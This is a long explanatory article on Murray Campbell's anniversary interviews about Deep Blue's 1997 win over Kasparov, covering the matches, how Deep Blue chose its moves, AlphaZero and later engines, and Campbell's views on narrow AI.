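# Murray Campbell on Deep Blue's legacy for modern AI: his anniversary interviews of 2017 and 2022

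## Murray Campbell, the 1997 match and the anniversary interviews

Murray Campbell is a Canadian computer scientist who helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match. Around the twentieth and twenty-fifth anniversaries, in 2017 and 2022, journalists and chess writers asked Campbell what the victory had meant. The question had become harder to answer since 1997, because he also had to explain why AI had moved on to methods that Deep Blue barely used.

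### From Alberta to IBM

Campbell took up chess at 11 or 12 and once won the championship of Alberta, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), an interview from September 2005. He played at expert level, below master. While still at school, he watched a chess program running at a University of Alberta open house, which inclined him towards computer science over physics or mathematics. His master's thesis there was about search, which means working through possible moves and replies to see where they lead, and particularly about how to divide that work among many processors.

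He then went to Carnegie Mellon University to take a doctorate under Hans Berliner, who led the team behind a chess machine named HiTech. A separate group of students was building a rival around a chip that one of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had designed. Campbell worked on both machines. He believed he was the only person who did, and he remembered it as uncomfortable at times. The students' machine, at first ChipTest and later Deep Thought, became the first computer to beat a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) in a tournament. An IBM employee on leave at Carnegie Mellon told his managers about it, and IBM hired Campbell and others from the group in late 1989. Kasparov beat Deep Thought easily in two games that year.

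Campbell was frank in 2005 about why IBM paid for seven years of work on chess. The company wanted good researchers and research on parallel computing, but it also wanted recognition, which people inside IBM Research called "luster".

In *20 Years after Deep Blue*, a June 2017 interview in Scientific American, Campbell said of his role on the team, "I was the AI expert." In 1989 that mostly meant symbolic AI, which is built from explicit rules, facts and search. Machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data or practice instead of being written by hand, was still too primitive to help much. Much of his own work went into the evaluation function, the part of a chess program that scores a position without looking further ahead. Before the 1997 match, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin came in daily, played against the machine and sent notes about suspicious moves. Campbell spent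 most of his time tracing the cause of each one, and sometimes the machine turned out to be right.

After Deep Blue, Campbell managed IBM projects on workforce planning, multimedia search and the detection of warning signs in health and financial data, according to *Murray Campbell*, a short biography from the Museum of the Moving Image. He later joined IBM's AI Foundations group. He was still at IBM in December 2025, when *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) listed him as one of five authors and gave his affiliation as IBM Research. The paper is about how to train a language model on a new task without damaging its existing abilities. IBM Research's undated staff directory, *People*, lists him as a Distinguished Research Scientist. He probably still works there in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

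### The two matches

Kasparov and Deep Blue first played each other in Philadelphia in February 1996. The team had received the final version of its chess chips only three weeks earlier, and programming errors crashed the system during the match. Deep Blue still won the opening game. Kasparov then won three games and drew two. With draws counting half a point, he won the match 4–2, a score also given in *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning. Campbell took Deep Blue's single win as proof that the team was on the right track.

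IBM asked for another match and returned with a machine that was about twice as fast and had more chess knowledge built into its chips. Play began on 3 May 1997 on the 35th floor of the Equitable Center in Manhattan, for a prize of $1.1 million, according to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022).

Kasparov won game one. The next day Campbell sat across the board from him and moved the pieces for Deep Blue. The machine played in a slow, strategic style that Kasparov had not expected from a computer, and he resigned. The following morning Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's adviser and a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, learned from colleagues that Kasparov could have drawn. Kasparov's second, Yury Dokhoian, told him as they walked down the street, and Friedel remembered that "Garry was petrified". Friedel told the story on a BBC radio programme, extracts of which appear in ChessBase's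 *25 years later* (2022).

The next three games were draws, which left the players level at 2½ points each before the last game on 11 May. Kasparov chose an opening in which Deep Blue gave up a knight for a huge attack, and he resigned after 19 moves, giving Deep Blue the match 3½–2½. The journalist Clive Thompson, in the MIT Technology Review article that opens Bunk's *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future*, writes that Kasparov realized he was doomed less than an hour into the game. Campbell had still expected a draw that morning. In 2005 he thought that Kasparov had brought the defeat on himself by leaving the closed, quiet positions that gave a human the best chance and choosing one that demanded accurate calculation at every move.

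### The random move, the accusation and the refused rematch

Near the end of game one, in a position it was already losing, Deep Blue made a move with no purpose. Campbell explained the cause to IDG News Service in 2017. Deep Blue had a set time for each move, and if it ran out of time in one particular way, a programming fault could make it play a random move. The team had seen this happen a few months earlier and thought it had fixed the problem, but it had fixed only four of the five ways the fault could occur. The random move was particularly bad, and the team resigned as soon as Kasparov replied. The programmers corrected the fault only after game two, the game that upset Kasparov most, though the fault did not occur in that game.

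According to a popular story, this bug was the hidden cause of the result. The magazine Distillations gives a strong version, in which Kasparov could not decide whether a human had interfered or the machine had shown a flash of creative thinking, and the puzzle was still unsettling him when he blundered in the last game. "I think it's just speculation," Campbell told IDG News Service. His teammate Benjamin disagreed on the BBC programme, saying that the move that really frightened Kasparov was a bug. ChessBase inserted the words placing that bug in the first game, though they fit what Campbell described.

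Neither Campbell nor Benjamin could have known what Kasparov was thinking. Friedel was much closer to him, since they ate breakfast, lunch and dinner together for two and a half weeks, and he described Kasparov's mood collapsing after game two and the missed draw. His account is better evidence than anything offered for the bug as the cause. But a baffling move on the first day may still have made Kasparov readier to believe in the machine's depth on the second.

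The suspicion of cheating also grew out of game two. Kasparov wanted printouts of the machine's calculations to check whether a human had helped it, and by Friedel's account IBM refused. By 2005 Campbell had a fair answer to the charge. Ordinary chess programs could by then find the moves that Kasparov thought inexplicable, around move 36, if they had enough time. If a weaker computer could find them, Deep Blue could have done so without a grandmaster's help. Still, refusing the printouts did not help IBM, because they were the only evidence that might have settled the matter at once.

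On the BBC programme in 2022, Campbell said that the accusation had tempered his pleasure in the victory, and that two decades passed before Kasparov withdrew it and apologized. This is Campbell's account, and he did not say where Kasparov withdrew the accusation or in what words. Yao (2022), in *IoT World Austin 2022*, reported that the two men shared a stage in Austin that November, where Kasparov accepted the defeat but pointed out that he had won the first match.

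Kasparov wanted a third match. He had given IBM a second chance after 1996 and expected the same in return. Campbell had also gone into the last game thinking that a draw and a rematch were likely. IBM declined. Twenty years later Campbell, speaking for the company as "we", explained that the team had shown that a computer could beat the champion, and "it was time to move on to other important research areas". He didn't mention that IBM also had little to gain by risking its victory in a rematch. Deep Blue never played another game, and IBM dismantled it. *Lessons from Chess* (2026), a paper on mathematics and AI, treats this as a warning of how quickly technology companies lose interest in a field once they have conquered it.

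### The interviews and how far to trust them

Campbell was answering questions about Deep Blue long before the anniversaries. Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* appeared three weeks after the 1996 match, and the museum recorded him in 2005. *5 Q's for Murray Campbell, Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM* (New, 2016) came out a few months before the first of the 2017 pieces, *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games* (Wagner, 2017), for the American broadcaster PBS. IBM marked the anniversary with a post on its Think blog, *20 Years After Deep Blue, a New Era in Human-Machine Collaboration*. The table lists the eight items from the two anniversary years. Neural networks, which come up in several of them, are learning systems made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths come from training.

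| Date | Outlet | Form | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | PBS NewsHour (Wagner) | Edited first-person text | Why chess was hard; the public's first sight of AI |
| 2017 | IBM, Think blog | Post signed with a job title | AI as an aid to people; IBM's Watson |
| June 2017 | Scientific American | Edited transcript | Building Deep Blue; how AI had changed since |
| 2017 | IDG News Service | Edited transcript | The bug; shared decisions; AI that can explain itself |
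| February 2022 | MIT Technology Review (Thompson, in Bunk) | Quotation in an article | Deep Blue's eclipse by neural networks |
| May 2022 | AI Business | Quotation and paraphrase in an article | Machine learning, its gaps, and what comes next |
| Reported September 2022 | BBC Radio 4, *The Reunion* (in ChessBase) | Broadcast, in printed excerpts | Memories of the match; the cheating charge |
| November 2022 | AI Summit, Austin (Yao) | Quotation and paraphrase from a public event | How narrow AI still was; chess as a preview of other fields |

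The two 2017 transcripts are the best evidence of what Campbell thought. Editors trimmed both but kept the questions and full-paragraph answers. The transcripts agree with each other, and with the 2005 oral history, on points that Campbell might have embellished over time. For instance, he describes Deep Thought as a student side project in 2005 and 2017, and in 2022 as something the group did "for a lark". The PBS text offers less, because Wagner removed the questions and kept only a short statement. It marked the anniversary of Deep Blue's single win in 1996, which probably explains why Campbell gives a search speed of 100 million positions a second there and up to 200 million elsewhere.

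The copy of IBM's post on the company's site gives no author's name, only the title "Distinguished Research Staff Member, Cognitive Computing, IBM". Scientific American gave Campbell that rank in that division in the same year, so he very probably signed the post, though he may not have written every line. It is written on the company's behalf throughout, and it includes a forecast that a billion people would be using Watson in some form by the end of 2017. Watson was the system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* for IBM in 2011, and by 2017 IBM was selling products under that name to hospitals, schools and tax preparers. It is safer to attribute a statement found only in this post to IBM than to treat it as Campbell's private opinion.

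The 2022 article in AI Business follows the wording of the 2017 post almost exactly when it says that AI falls short of people in common sense and in strategic and creative thinking, and when it describes Deep Blue's "programmed understanding" of chess. The reporter may have worked from the post, or Campbell may have repeated himself, but either way the two are not independent evidence. The article is also the source for his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, was still decades away. It quotes him directly only on whether AGI is possible. The timing comes from the reporter's paraphrase, which treats AGI and a "super intelligence beyond any human ability" as the same thing, though a person could easily expect AGI much sooner.

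The printed record of the BBC programme is rough. ChessBase attributes the programme to BBC Four, a television channel, although the production credit on the same page names BBC Radio 4, and the excerpts print "chest positions" for "chess positions". The excerpts are reliable enough to show who held which opinion, but not to support an argument that depends on exact wording. Thompson's article is a magazine feature arguing that Deep Blue lost out to neural networks but may yet be vindicated, and quotations in such a feature are used to support its argument.

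Yao's report from Austin contains some of Campbell's most useful remarks. He divided a field's history into four phases, by how much a human expert can still add to the computer's work. In the first, computers are too weak to help a strong player. In the second, they do certain things quite well while people remain in charge. Yao reports that he placed software engineering in the first phase because computers were already "very good at doing certain things" for programmers. That matches his description of the second phase, so either he misspoke or she misheard him.

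Campbell gave all these interviews as an IBM employee, and his examples of machines helping people draw heavily on IBM's own work, much of it in medicine. Neither 2017 transcript includes a question about how well Watson was doing with its customers, and Campbell had little reason to volunteer doubts about his employer's product. This does not make his opinions insincere, since he was already saying in 1996, years before IBM sold Watson, that people and computers have different strengths.

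Campbell later recalled in Austin that IBM avoided calling Deep Blue artificial intelligence in 1997 because the film *2001*, with its murderous computer, had left the public uneasy about AI. "We often used the term data analytics or data science," he said, to soften the description, though Deep Blue was an AI system "as we now call it". The phrase "data science" was rare in 1997, so he may have been substituting a later term for the one IBM used. By 2017 IBM was freely using "AI" to promote Watson, and Campbell described himself that year as the team's AI expert.

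## How Deep Blue chose its moves, and what learning later changed

Deep Blue chose its moves by combining very fast search with chess knowledge that people had put in by hand. Campbell outlined this process briefly for Scientific American in 2017. The full technical account is *Deep Blue*, a paper that Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) finished four years after the match and published in a journal in 2002. They listed five factors behind the win: the chess chip, parallel search at several levels, extra-deep search of selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

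### One move, step by step

In the opening, Deep Blue often played moves from a stored library instead of calculating them. Campbell told Scientific American that every chess program has such a library, to save time and to reach reasonable positions. Grandmasters helped the team choose the moves for Deep Blue's library, which held about 4,000 positions. Outside the library, a database of about 700,000 games biased the machine's choice towards moves that strong players had played and won with.

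Once the game moved beyond known positions, Deep Blue began to search. Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. One of the machine's 30 general-purpose processors searched the first few plies and divided the resulting positions among the others. These searched a few plies further, then passed their positions to the chess chips, 16 to a processor and 480 in all. The chips usually searched the last four or five plies. Because the number of positions multiplies with every ply, the chips did nearly all of the work. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) credited them with most of the machine's computing power.

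At the end of each line of moves, a chip scored the position. Its evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or a king without shelter, and added up their values. The chip first made a quick calculation based on the pieces and their squares, and made the slower, detailed one only if it could affect the choice of move. If pieces were being exchanged, it followed the captures until the position was quiet, because a simple count in the middle of an exchange would mislead.

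The scores then passed back up through the processors. At each position in the search, the program assumed that Deep Blue would choose the move with the best score for itself and that Kasparov would choose the move that was worst for Deep Blue. Deep Blue then played the first move of the resulting line.

Deep Blue searched some lines much deeper than others. If a player had only one good reply, for example, the program treated the line as forced and searched it further. Campbell put the normal depth at six to eight pairs of moves, or 12 to 16 plies, and the maximum at 20 pairs or more. The lower end of that normal range is safer, since the technical paper gives an average of 12.2 plies for a three-minute search.

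### The arithmetic of pruning

A player in the middle of a game has roughly 40 legal moves, so looking 12 plies ahead would mean following 40^12 lines, about 1.7 × 10^19. At 200 million positions a second, that would take more than 2,600 years.

Deep Blue could skip almost all of them by using alpha-beta pruning, a method that was already decades old. Suppose the program has found that one move leads to an equal game. It turns to a second move and finds that the opponent can answer by winning a knight. It doesn't need to examine the other 39 answers, because the second move is already worse than the first, and how much worse doesn't matter. This pruning always finds the same score for the best move as a search of every line would.

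The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. In the ideal case, it always tries the best move first. To show that a move is good, it must consider all the opponent's replies, but to refute a bad move it needs only one. It then has to consider every move only at every second ply, and the count for 12 plies falls to about 2 × 40^6, or 8.2 billion positions. Deep Blue could search that many in 41 seconds at its highest usual speed, well within the roughly three minutes a player has for an average move at tournament pace.

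Real searches fell short of this ideal. No program always tries the best move first, and following captures and forced lines added positions that the formula leaves out. Deep Blue's 480 chips, running at two million positions a second each, could also in principle have examined almost a billion positions a second, but in its longer searches during the match it averaged 126 million. Pruning is hard to divide among processors because one processor's results often determine whether another's work is necessary.

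### The label "brute force"

"Brute force" loosely means winning by examining huge numbers of positions instead of selecting a few good ones. Campbell did not think it described Deep Blue. In The Verge's *Deep Blue developer speaks on how to beat Go and crack chess* (2016), he said the team had realized that "a pure brute-force approach wouldn't be good enough" against the world champion. He said that early AI programs had tried to play like people, who consider only a handful of moves, and had lost to programs that looked at everything and judged it crudely. The cruder approach then proved insufficient too. People follow the critical lines very deeply, and Deep Blue had to be able to do the same.

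In 2017 Campbell credited Deep Blue's improvement between the two matches to its added chess knowledge as well as its doubled speed. Calculation supports giving knowledge some of the credit. With 40 moves to choose from and ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6.3 on average, so doubling the speed lets the machine search less than half a ply deeper.

But nobody played a match between the old chips and the new ones at equal speed, and two six-game matches against a human are far too few to show how much each change contributed.

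"Brute force" is a fair description of the broad base of Deep Blue's search, but a poor one of the forced lines it followed or the scores it gave positions. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 essay about chess programs on old computers, calls Deep Blue's algorithms simple by today's standards and attributes its strength to computing power. Near the top of the search, the machine considered every legal move, however silly, and discarded one only after finding a refutation. Hsu had also begun with speed in mind. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer from Bell Labs, a thousand times faster. By the time he designed the final chip, speed had become secondary to fitting as much chess knowledge onto it as possible. In 2017 Campbell called the machine a "hybrid", meaning that it combined ordinary processors with special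 chips, but the word also suits its method.

### Why people supplied the knowledge

Deep Blue's team wrote and adjusted almost all of its evaluation function by hand, whereas programs now learn such things for themselves. Campbell told Scientific American that learning methods were primitive at the time, that the hardware could not support large neural networks, and that large collections of data did not exist and no one had a clear idea that they would be useful. The hardware and data problems reinforced each other, because it "wouldn't have paid" to build a huge data set that no computer could process.

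Hand-written knowledge also works well in chess. Campbell told The Verge that a "medium-good" player like himself could write a decent evaluation function in a few hours, since counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning. Combined with a deep search, even a rough score produces very good play.

IBM has stated that Deep Blue did use some machine learning. The two accounts are compatible, because the learning was a small part of the whole. Gerald Tesauro, a colleague of Campbell's at IBM, used examples of expert choices to adjust some of the king-safety values.

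Tesauro's other work is harder to reconcile with the word "primitive". In the early 1990s, in the same research division, he built a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. So learning could already produce an excellent game program before Deep Blue existed. It worked in backgammon partly because the dice make deep calculation less useful, and good judgment of the position helps a lot. In chess, a single overlooked capture can ruin a position that looks healthy, and the networks of the time were too small and slow to compensate. Campbell's claim is true of chess in the 1990s, but not of games in general.

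### The forecast about AlphaGo

Campbell told The Verge in March 2016 that he expected AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, to win a close match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won 4–1.

AlphaGo relied on two neural networks. As Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains, a policy network reduced the number of moves to consider, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. Learned evaluation helped greatly in Go, where counting pieces reveals little because both sides usually have about the same number. DeepMind first trained the program on human games, and it then improved by playing against itself.

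Campbell suspected that the same approach could produce a chess program better than any grandmaster, but not one better than the best existing programs. He argued that search mattered far more in chess and that there was "really no substitute" for it. Komodo, the best program he knew, searched extremely efficiently, and he thought that matching it would "require a different breakthrough".

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017 and published the full results a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018). AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random connection strengths. It had no opening library and no human games to learn from.

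For any position the network produced two things: a probability for each legal move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. AlphaZero used these to guide a search, chose a move, and played on against itself until the game ended with some actual result, z. Training then adjusted the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p

The first part shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one. In the second, π stands for how often the search had tried each move, and this part shrinks as the network's first guesses come to resemble what the search preferred after some thought. A better network produced a better search, which in turn gave the network better examples to learn from. (A further small term kept the connection strengths from growing too large.)

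The search itself was quite unlike Deep Blue's. AlphaZero ran down the tree of moves again and again, 800 times for each move during training, and at every position took the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's initial probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c sets the balance between the two parts. A move with a high initial probability is searched early. Its bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its results are poor, the search shifts to other moves. AlphaZero could therefore spend almost no time on most legal moves, whereas alpha-beta pruning has to refute each of them.

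DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI processors to generate AlphaZero's practice games, about 44 million in nine hours. After about four hours, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In the first published match, of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected to the conditions, with some justification, because Stockfish had to play at a fixed minute per move and without an opening library. For the 2018 paper, DeepMind ran 1,000 games with three hours a side plus 15 seconds for each move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

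Campbell had been wrong about the best chess programs. His forecast was still partly right, since he meant AlphaGo's approach "as it stands" and DeepMind did change it. AlphaZero merged the two networks into one and trained without human games. But it used the same general kind of search as AlphaGo, and Campbell had thought search was where a breakthrough would be necessary. He had underestimated how much a good learned judgment could reduce the searching a chess program has to do.

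The science journal that published the paper asked Campbell for a commentary. In *Mastering board games* (2018), he described the older programs, including his own, as largely the product of human engineering, full of elaborate evaluation functions and tricks that worked for only one game. AlphaZero had learned three games by a single method, and he thought it had closed a decades-long chapter of AI research and that researchers would have to find harder games. This was consistent with what he had told The Verge, that he would be more impressed if DeepMind's method worked for many games and looked forward to seeing it learn Go without human examples.

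His point that search has no substitute has held up better. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a large network to choose moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people but was still weaker than the top programs. It had also learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching.

Since 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to score positions, while its search still relies on alpha-beta pruning. According to the program's documentation, quoted in the chess forum post *SF wiki exploration*, the old hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker, and the developers removed it in August 2023. On the Elo rating scale for chess players, a 200-point lead means an expected score of about three points out of four. Stockfish is the best chess program today, and even with a learned evaluation,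 its design is closer to what Campbell valued in Komodo than to AlphaZero.

### Modern software on a 1996 computer

Campbell also remarked in 2016 that programmers had refined their algorithms so far that a smartphone could probably beat just about anybody. In November 2026 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini tested a more extreme version of this idea in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*. He bought a used desktop computer with a 200 MHz Pentium Pro processor and 64 megabytes of memory. It would have cost four or five thousand dollars in 1996, while IBM spent millions on Deep Blue. Carlini had language models write the code that adapted two chess programs to the computer, Stockfish and Crafty, a strong program from 1996.

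| Program | Computer | Elo at 1 second a move | Elo at 10 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern desktop | 2614 ± 97 | – |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 |
| Stockfish, simple port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 |
| Stockfish, tuned to the machine | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 |

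The tuned Stockfish reached a rating of 3180 ± 80 at 30 seconds a move. Carlini estimated that it would reach 3300 ± 87 at the pace of a classical game, which allows several minutes a move. By comparison, Kasparov was rated just under 2800, and Carlini put Deep Blue at 2700.

The 3300 is an extrapolation, because one old computer cannot play enough slow games to measure it. Carlini assumed a gain of 70 points each time the thinking time triples, then subtracted 50 points for diminishing returns. In his data, the gain per tripling had already fallen from about 125 points between 1 and 10 seconds to 71 between 10 and 30. The true figure could be somewhat under 3300, but even the measured 3180 is almost 400 points above Kasparov's rating. Notarianni (2026) points out in *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi* that no such match took place. Programs also earn their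 ratings mostly against other programs, so the comparison with a human's rating is approximate, though the gap is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

Carlini attributes 720 of the 1,335 points gained since 1996 to better programming and the rest to better hardware. In the first three rows of the table, modern methods raised Crafty by 719 points on the old computer, and a modern computer raised the old program by 615. The difference is about as large as the margin of error, so the one-second ratings alone do not show that programming contributed more. In a direct match of 100 games, which is better evidence, a modern program on the Pentium Pro won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5 against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware.

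The 720 points come from several kinds of change. Some are to the search, such as late move reductions, which make the program look less deeply at moves it ranks low. Others improve how it handles captures at the end of a line, and one replaces the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. The 250 points in Stockfish's documentation give some idea of how much the network adds, but they were measured on modern processors, which run neural networks far more efficiently than a Pentium Pro can.

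An earlier experiment separates the effect of learning from other improvements more clearly. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8, limited to the computing power of a 1997 desktop, still rated about 3,000. Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero beat, had no neural network. Better search and better hand-written knowledge would therefore have been enough to overtake Kasparov on an ordinary computer, and learning added further strength.

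A programmer in 1996 could have used those search methods immediately if anyone had thought of them. A Pentium Pro can also run one of Stockfish's neural networks, but training the network takes billions of positions that other programs have already scored. Much as Campbell said, neither that data nor the computers to produce it existed in 1996.

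## What Campbell said the victory proved and did not prove

Campbell said that in the 1997 match a computer had beaten the world champion, and the public had watched a machine succeed at something that seemed to need intelligence. He also said that chess was an unusually tidy problem, that researchers had learned little about general intelligence from winning at it, and that later AI shared some of Deep Blue's limits. That last claim has held up less well than the first two.

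### Six games as evidence

Campbell told Scientific American that when IBM hired the team, it wanted to know whether the very best players had some ability that computers would not match for the foreseeable future. His group thought a computer was a few years from winning, while other researchers thought it was decades away. A single match victory settles that question, but it is much weaker evidence that Deep Blue was as good as Kasparov. Campbell described the goal both ways. He told Scientific American that the aim was to show that a computer could defeat the champion in a match, but told IDG News Service, in an interview carried by CIO, that it was to equal the strongest human players.

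Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, which is 3½ points out of 6, or 58.3%. The Elo system converts an expected score p into a rating difference D:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

With p = 0.583, D is 58 points, a small edge. The six results varied a lot around their average. Their squared deviations add up to 0.708, and dividing by five (one less than the number of games) gives a variance of 0.142 per game. The standard error of the average is then √(0.142 / 6), or 0.154. One standard error either side of 58.3% gives a range of 43.0% to 73.7%, or about −50 to +180 Elo points by the formula. The more usual margin of two standard errors gives a range of about −170 to +360 points.

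Deep Blue may well have been the weaker player. If two equal opponents drew half their games, as these two did, each would have a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. It would have taken about 80 games to show that an edge of 58 rating points was real. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, but it was never played.

Campbell was confident that the 1997 machine was much better than its predecessor, but before the match he thought a draw was the most likely result. Between equally matched players, 3–3 is the most likely single score, though it occurs only 23% of the time. The match would have ended 3–3 if Kasparov had found the draw he missed in game two and the other games had gone the same way.

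The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, who followed the match closely, thought Kasparov had played the better chess. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, written soon afterwards, they noted that he had a dominating position in game three, that he missed at least one win in game four, and that many onlookers expected him to win game five. They thought he collapsed in game six probably because he played two familiar opening moves in the wrong order. They also doubted that Deep Blue had shown it could beat the other top grandmasters, such as Anatoly Karpov. Still, defending bad positions is part of playing well, and Deep Blue saved games three, four and five. Schaeffer and Plaat also called its play in game two magnificent.

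The journalist Steven Levy argued in 2017 that IBM's psychological tactics had also mattered. Kasparov complained at the time of a hostile atmosphere and of a venue arranged for the machine's convenience. IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, so it was also paying the supposedly neutral officials. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had a point about this dual role, but added that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. A champion's nerves are part of any match, so the tactics do not invalidate the victory, though they make the score a poorer measure of the quality of the chess.

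Schaeffer also objected, and repeated to Wagner in 2017, that Deep Blue played exhibition matches with no title at stake, though many people believe it became world champion. His own checkers program, Chinook, had qualified through tournaments before it won a title in 1994. In 1997 he and Plaat had been blunter: "IBM bought the right to play Kasparov; they did not earn it." Schaeffer had a rival claim to defend, but he was right about the title. The objection also bears on Deep Blue's strength, because qualifying would have involved many more games against many more opponents than the match did.

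Carlini later estimated Deep Blue's rating at 2700, roughly 100 points below Kasparov's, which is well within the wider range. The match showed only that a computer could win, but later programs left no doubt that computers could outplay any champion.

### What the public saw

Campbell told New in 2016 that the victory was a milestone because many people realized for the first time "that computers could succeed at a task that was thought to require intelligence". He told Wagner that people in the 1990s knew computers from mundane work such as payroll, while everybody associated chess with clever people. A win at chess looked to him like "a sign that great things were to come".

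The Computer History Museum likens the reception of Deep Blue's victory to that of the moon landing. More than 300 journalists were accredited, and IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million. This attention doesn't show what ordinary people concluded, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought the newspapers had encouraged them to conclude far too much. They complained that reporters had created "the false image of a technological monster". They wrote that beating the champion was an important milestone, but a minor one compared with the real-world problems that AI researchers wanted to solve.

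Campbell's phrase "thought to require" allows that chess may not require much intelligence, at least from a computer. He came close to saying so in a lecture in Prague in April 2024. According to *The Evolving Role of Games in AI* (Krutský, 2024), he explained that chess is hard for a machine only because there are so many possible positions. Simple programs can cope with that if they have enough computing power, and they neither look nor perform like human brains.

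Campbell thought early researchers had made the same mistake as the public. They had concentrated on slow, deliberate reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, and underestimated fast, intuitive thinking, which he calls System 1. This helps explain why AI could beat the world chess champion in 1997 and still struggle to recognize what was in a photograph.

### Chess as a closed problem

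Chess is a perfect-information game, in which both players see everything relevant to the next move. It also has fixed rules, a clear goal and no element of chance. Campbell had been contrasting it with messier problems for years. In Eadicicco's *IBM Researcher* (2016), he pointed out that people must often make decisions with incomplete or not fully reliable information, and that they also have to deal with language.

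Campbell's harshest verdict on Deep Blue appeared in Thompson's MIT Technology Review article, which ArnoldIT's *AI—Past, Present, and Future* (2022) quotes at length. The project had taken a dozen years and an estimated $100 million, but Campbell said it "didn't lead to the breakthroughs" that would have given its AI a huge impact on the world. He added that very few problems come with all the information needed to make the right decision, and that most involve unknowns and randomness. Thompson, rather than Campbell, made the article's stronger statement that the team discovered no real principles of intelligence.

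Judging Deep Blue by its lack of breakthroughs may be harsh. The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in May 1997, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, that AI had no prospect of a grand theory of thought and that progress in chess had come from many small improvements. He saw the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. On that view, Deep Blue was ordinary AI research that drew unusual public attention. Deep learning later had a huge impact, though, so Campbell was right that Deep Blue's methods missed something.

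His list of what made chess easy was a fair guide to what researchers would tackle next. Tesauro's neural network had already succeeded at backgammon, which involves dice. Watson handled the language of *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In January 2017 Carnegie Mellon's Libratus beat four of the world's top poker players without seeing their cards. Its builders told Wagner that this took a fundamentally different approach from chess, because each player has to treat an opponent's bets as clues to the hidden hand. Each of these games lacked one of the simplifications of chess but kept most of the others.

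According to Krutský, Campbell said in a lecture in Prague that neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero had brought general intelligence any closer. This is easy to accept for Deep Blue but doubtful for AlphaZero. Three months after the lecture, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method to prove mathematical theorems. AlphaZero's method of improving through practice had carried over from board games to a much larger subject, even though its skill at chess had not.

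### From Deep Blue's narrowness to modern AI

Narrow AI does one kind of task, and people must rebuild or retrain it for another. Deep Blue was an extreme case, since much of its chess knowledge was built into its chips. "If you change the rules even a little bit," Campbell told AI Business in May 2022, the team would have to start over. "Similarly," he added, "present day AI systems tend to be very narrow."

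Despite the word "similarly", Deep Blue and the systems that Campbell described to Lyle in *Deep Blue C:* (2019) were narrow for different reasons. Deep Blue was narrow because people had designed it for chess, while the later systems were narrow because they needed retraining for every new or changed task. Retraining took a lot of time and computing power, but it didn't require anyone to invent a new machine. AlphaZero, for instance, needed a separately trained network for each of its three games, but no new method.

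Language models weakened the comparison further, because a single trained model could translate, summarize and write code. According to Yao, Campbell told an audience in Austin in November 2022 that large language models had started to shift the trend over the previous two or three years. But he still considered most AI systems "as narrow now as they were in 1997". Kasparov, also on stage, went further and said that machines had yet to find a way to transfer what they learned from one closed system to another. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. Campbell was probably right about most AI systems then in use, but language models, the exception he mentioned, became the main line of development.

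In Prague in 2024, Campbell suggested testing for generality with interactive games such as text adventures, which could show whether an algorithm performs well on games it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a very similar benchmark, though its games are visual. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting, then reach the goal.

The benchmark scores efficiency on each level by comparing the number of actions a model took, both to explore and to carry out the final solution, with a human baseline. A level can earn up to 115%, but the total score ranges from 0 to 100%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

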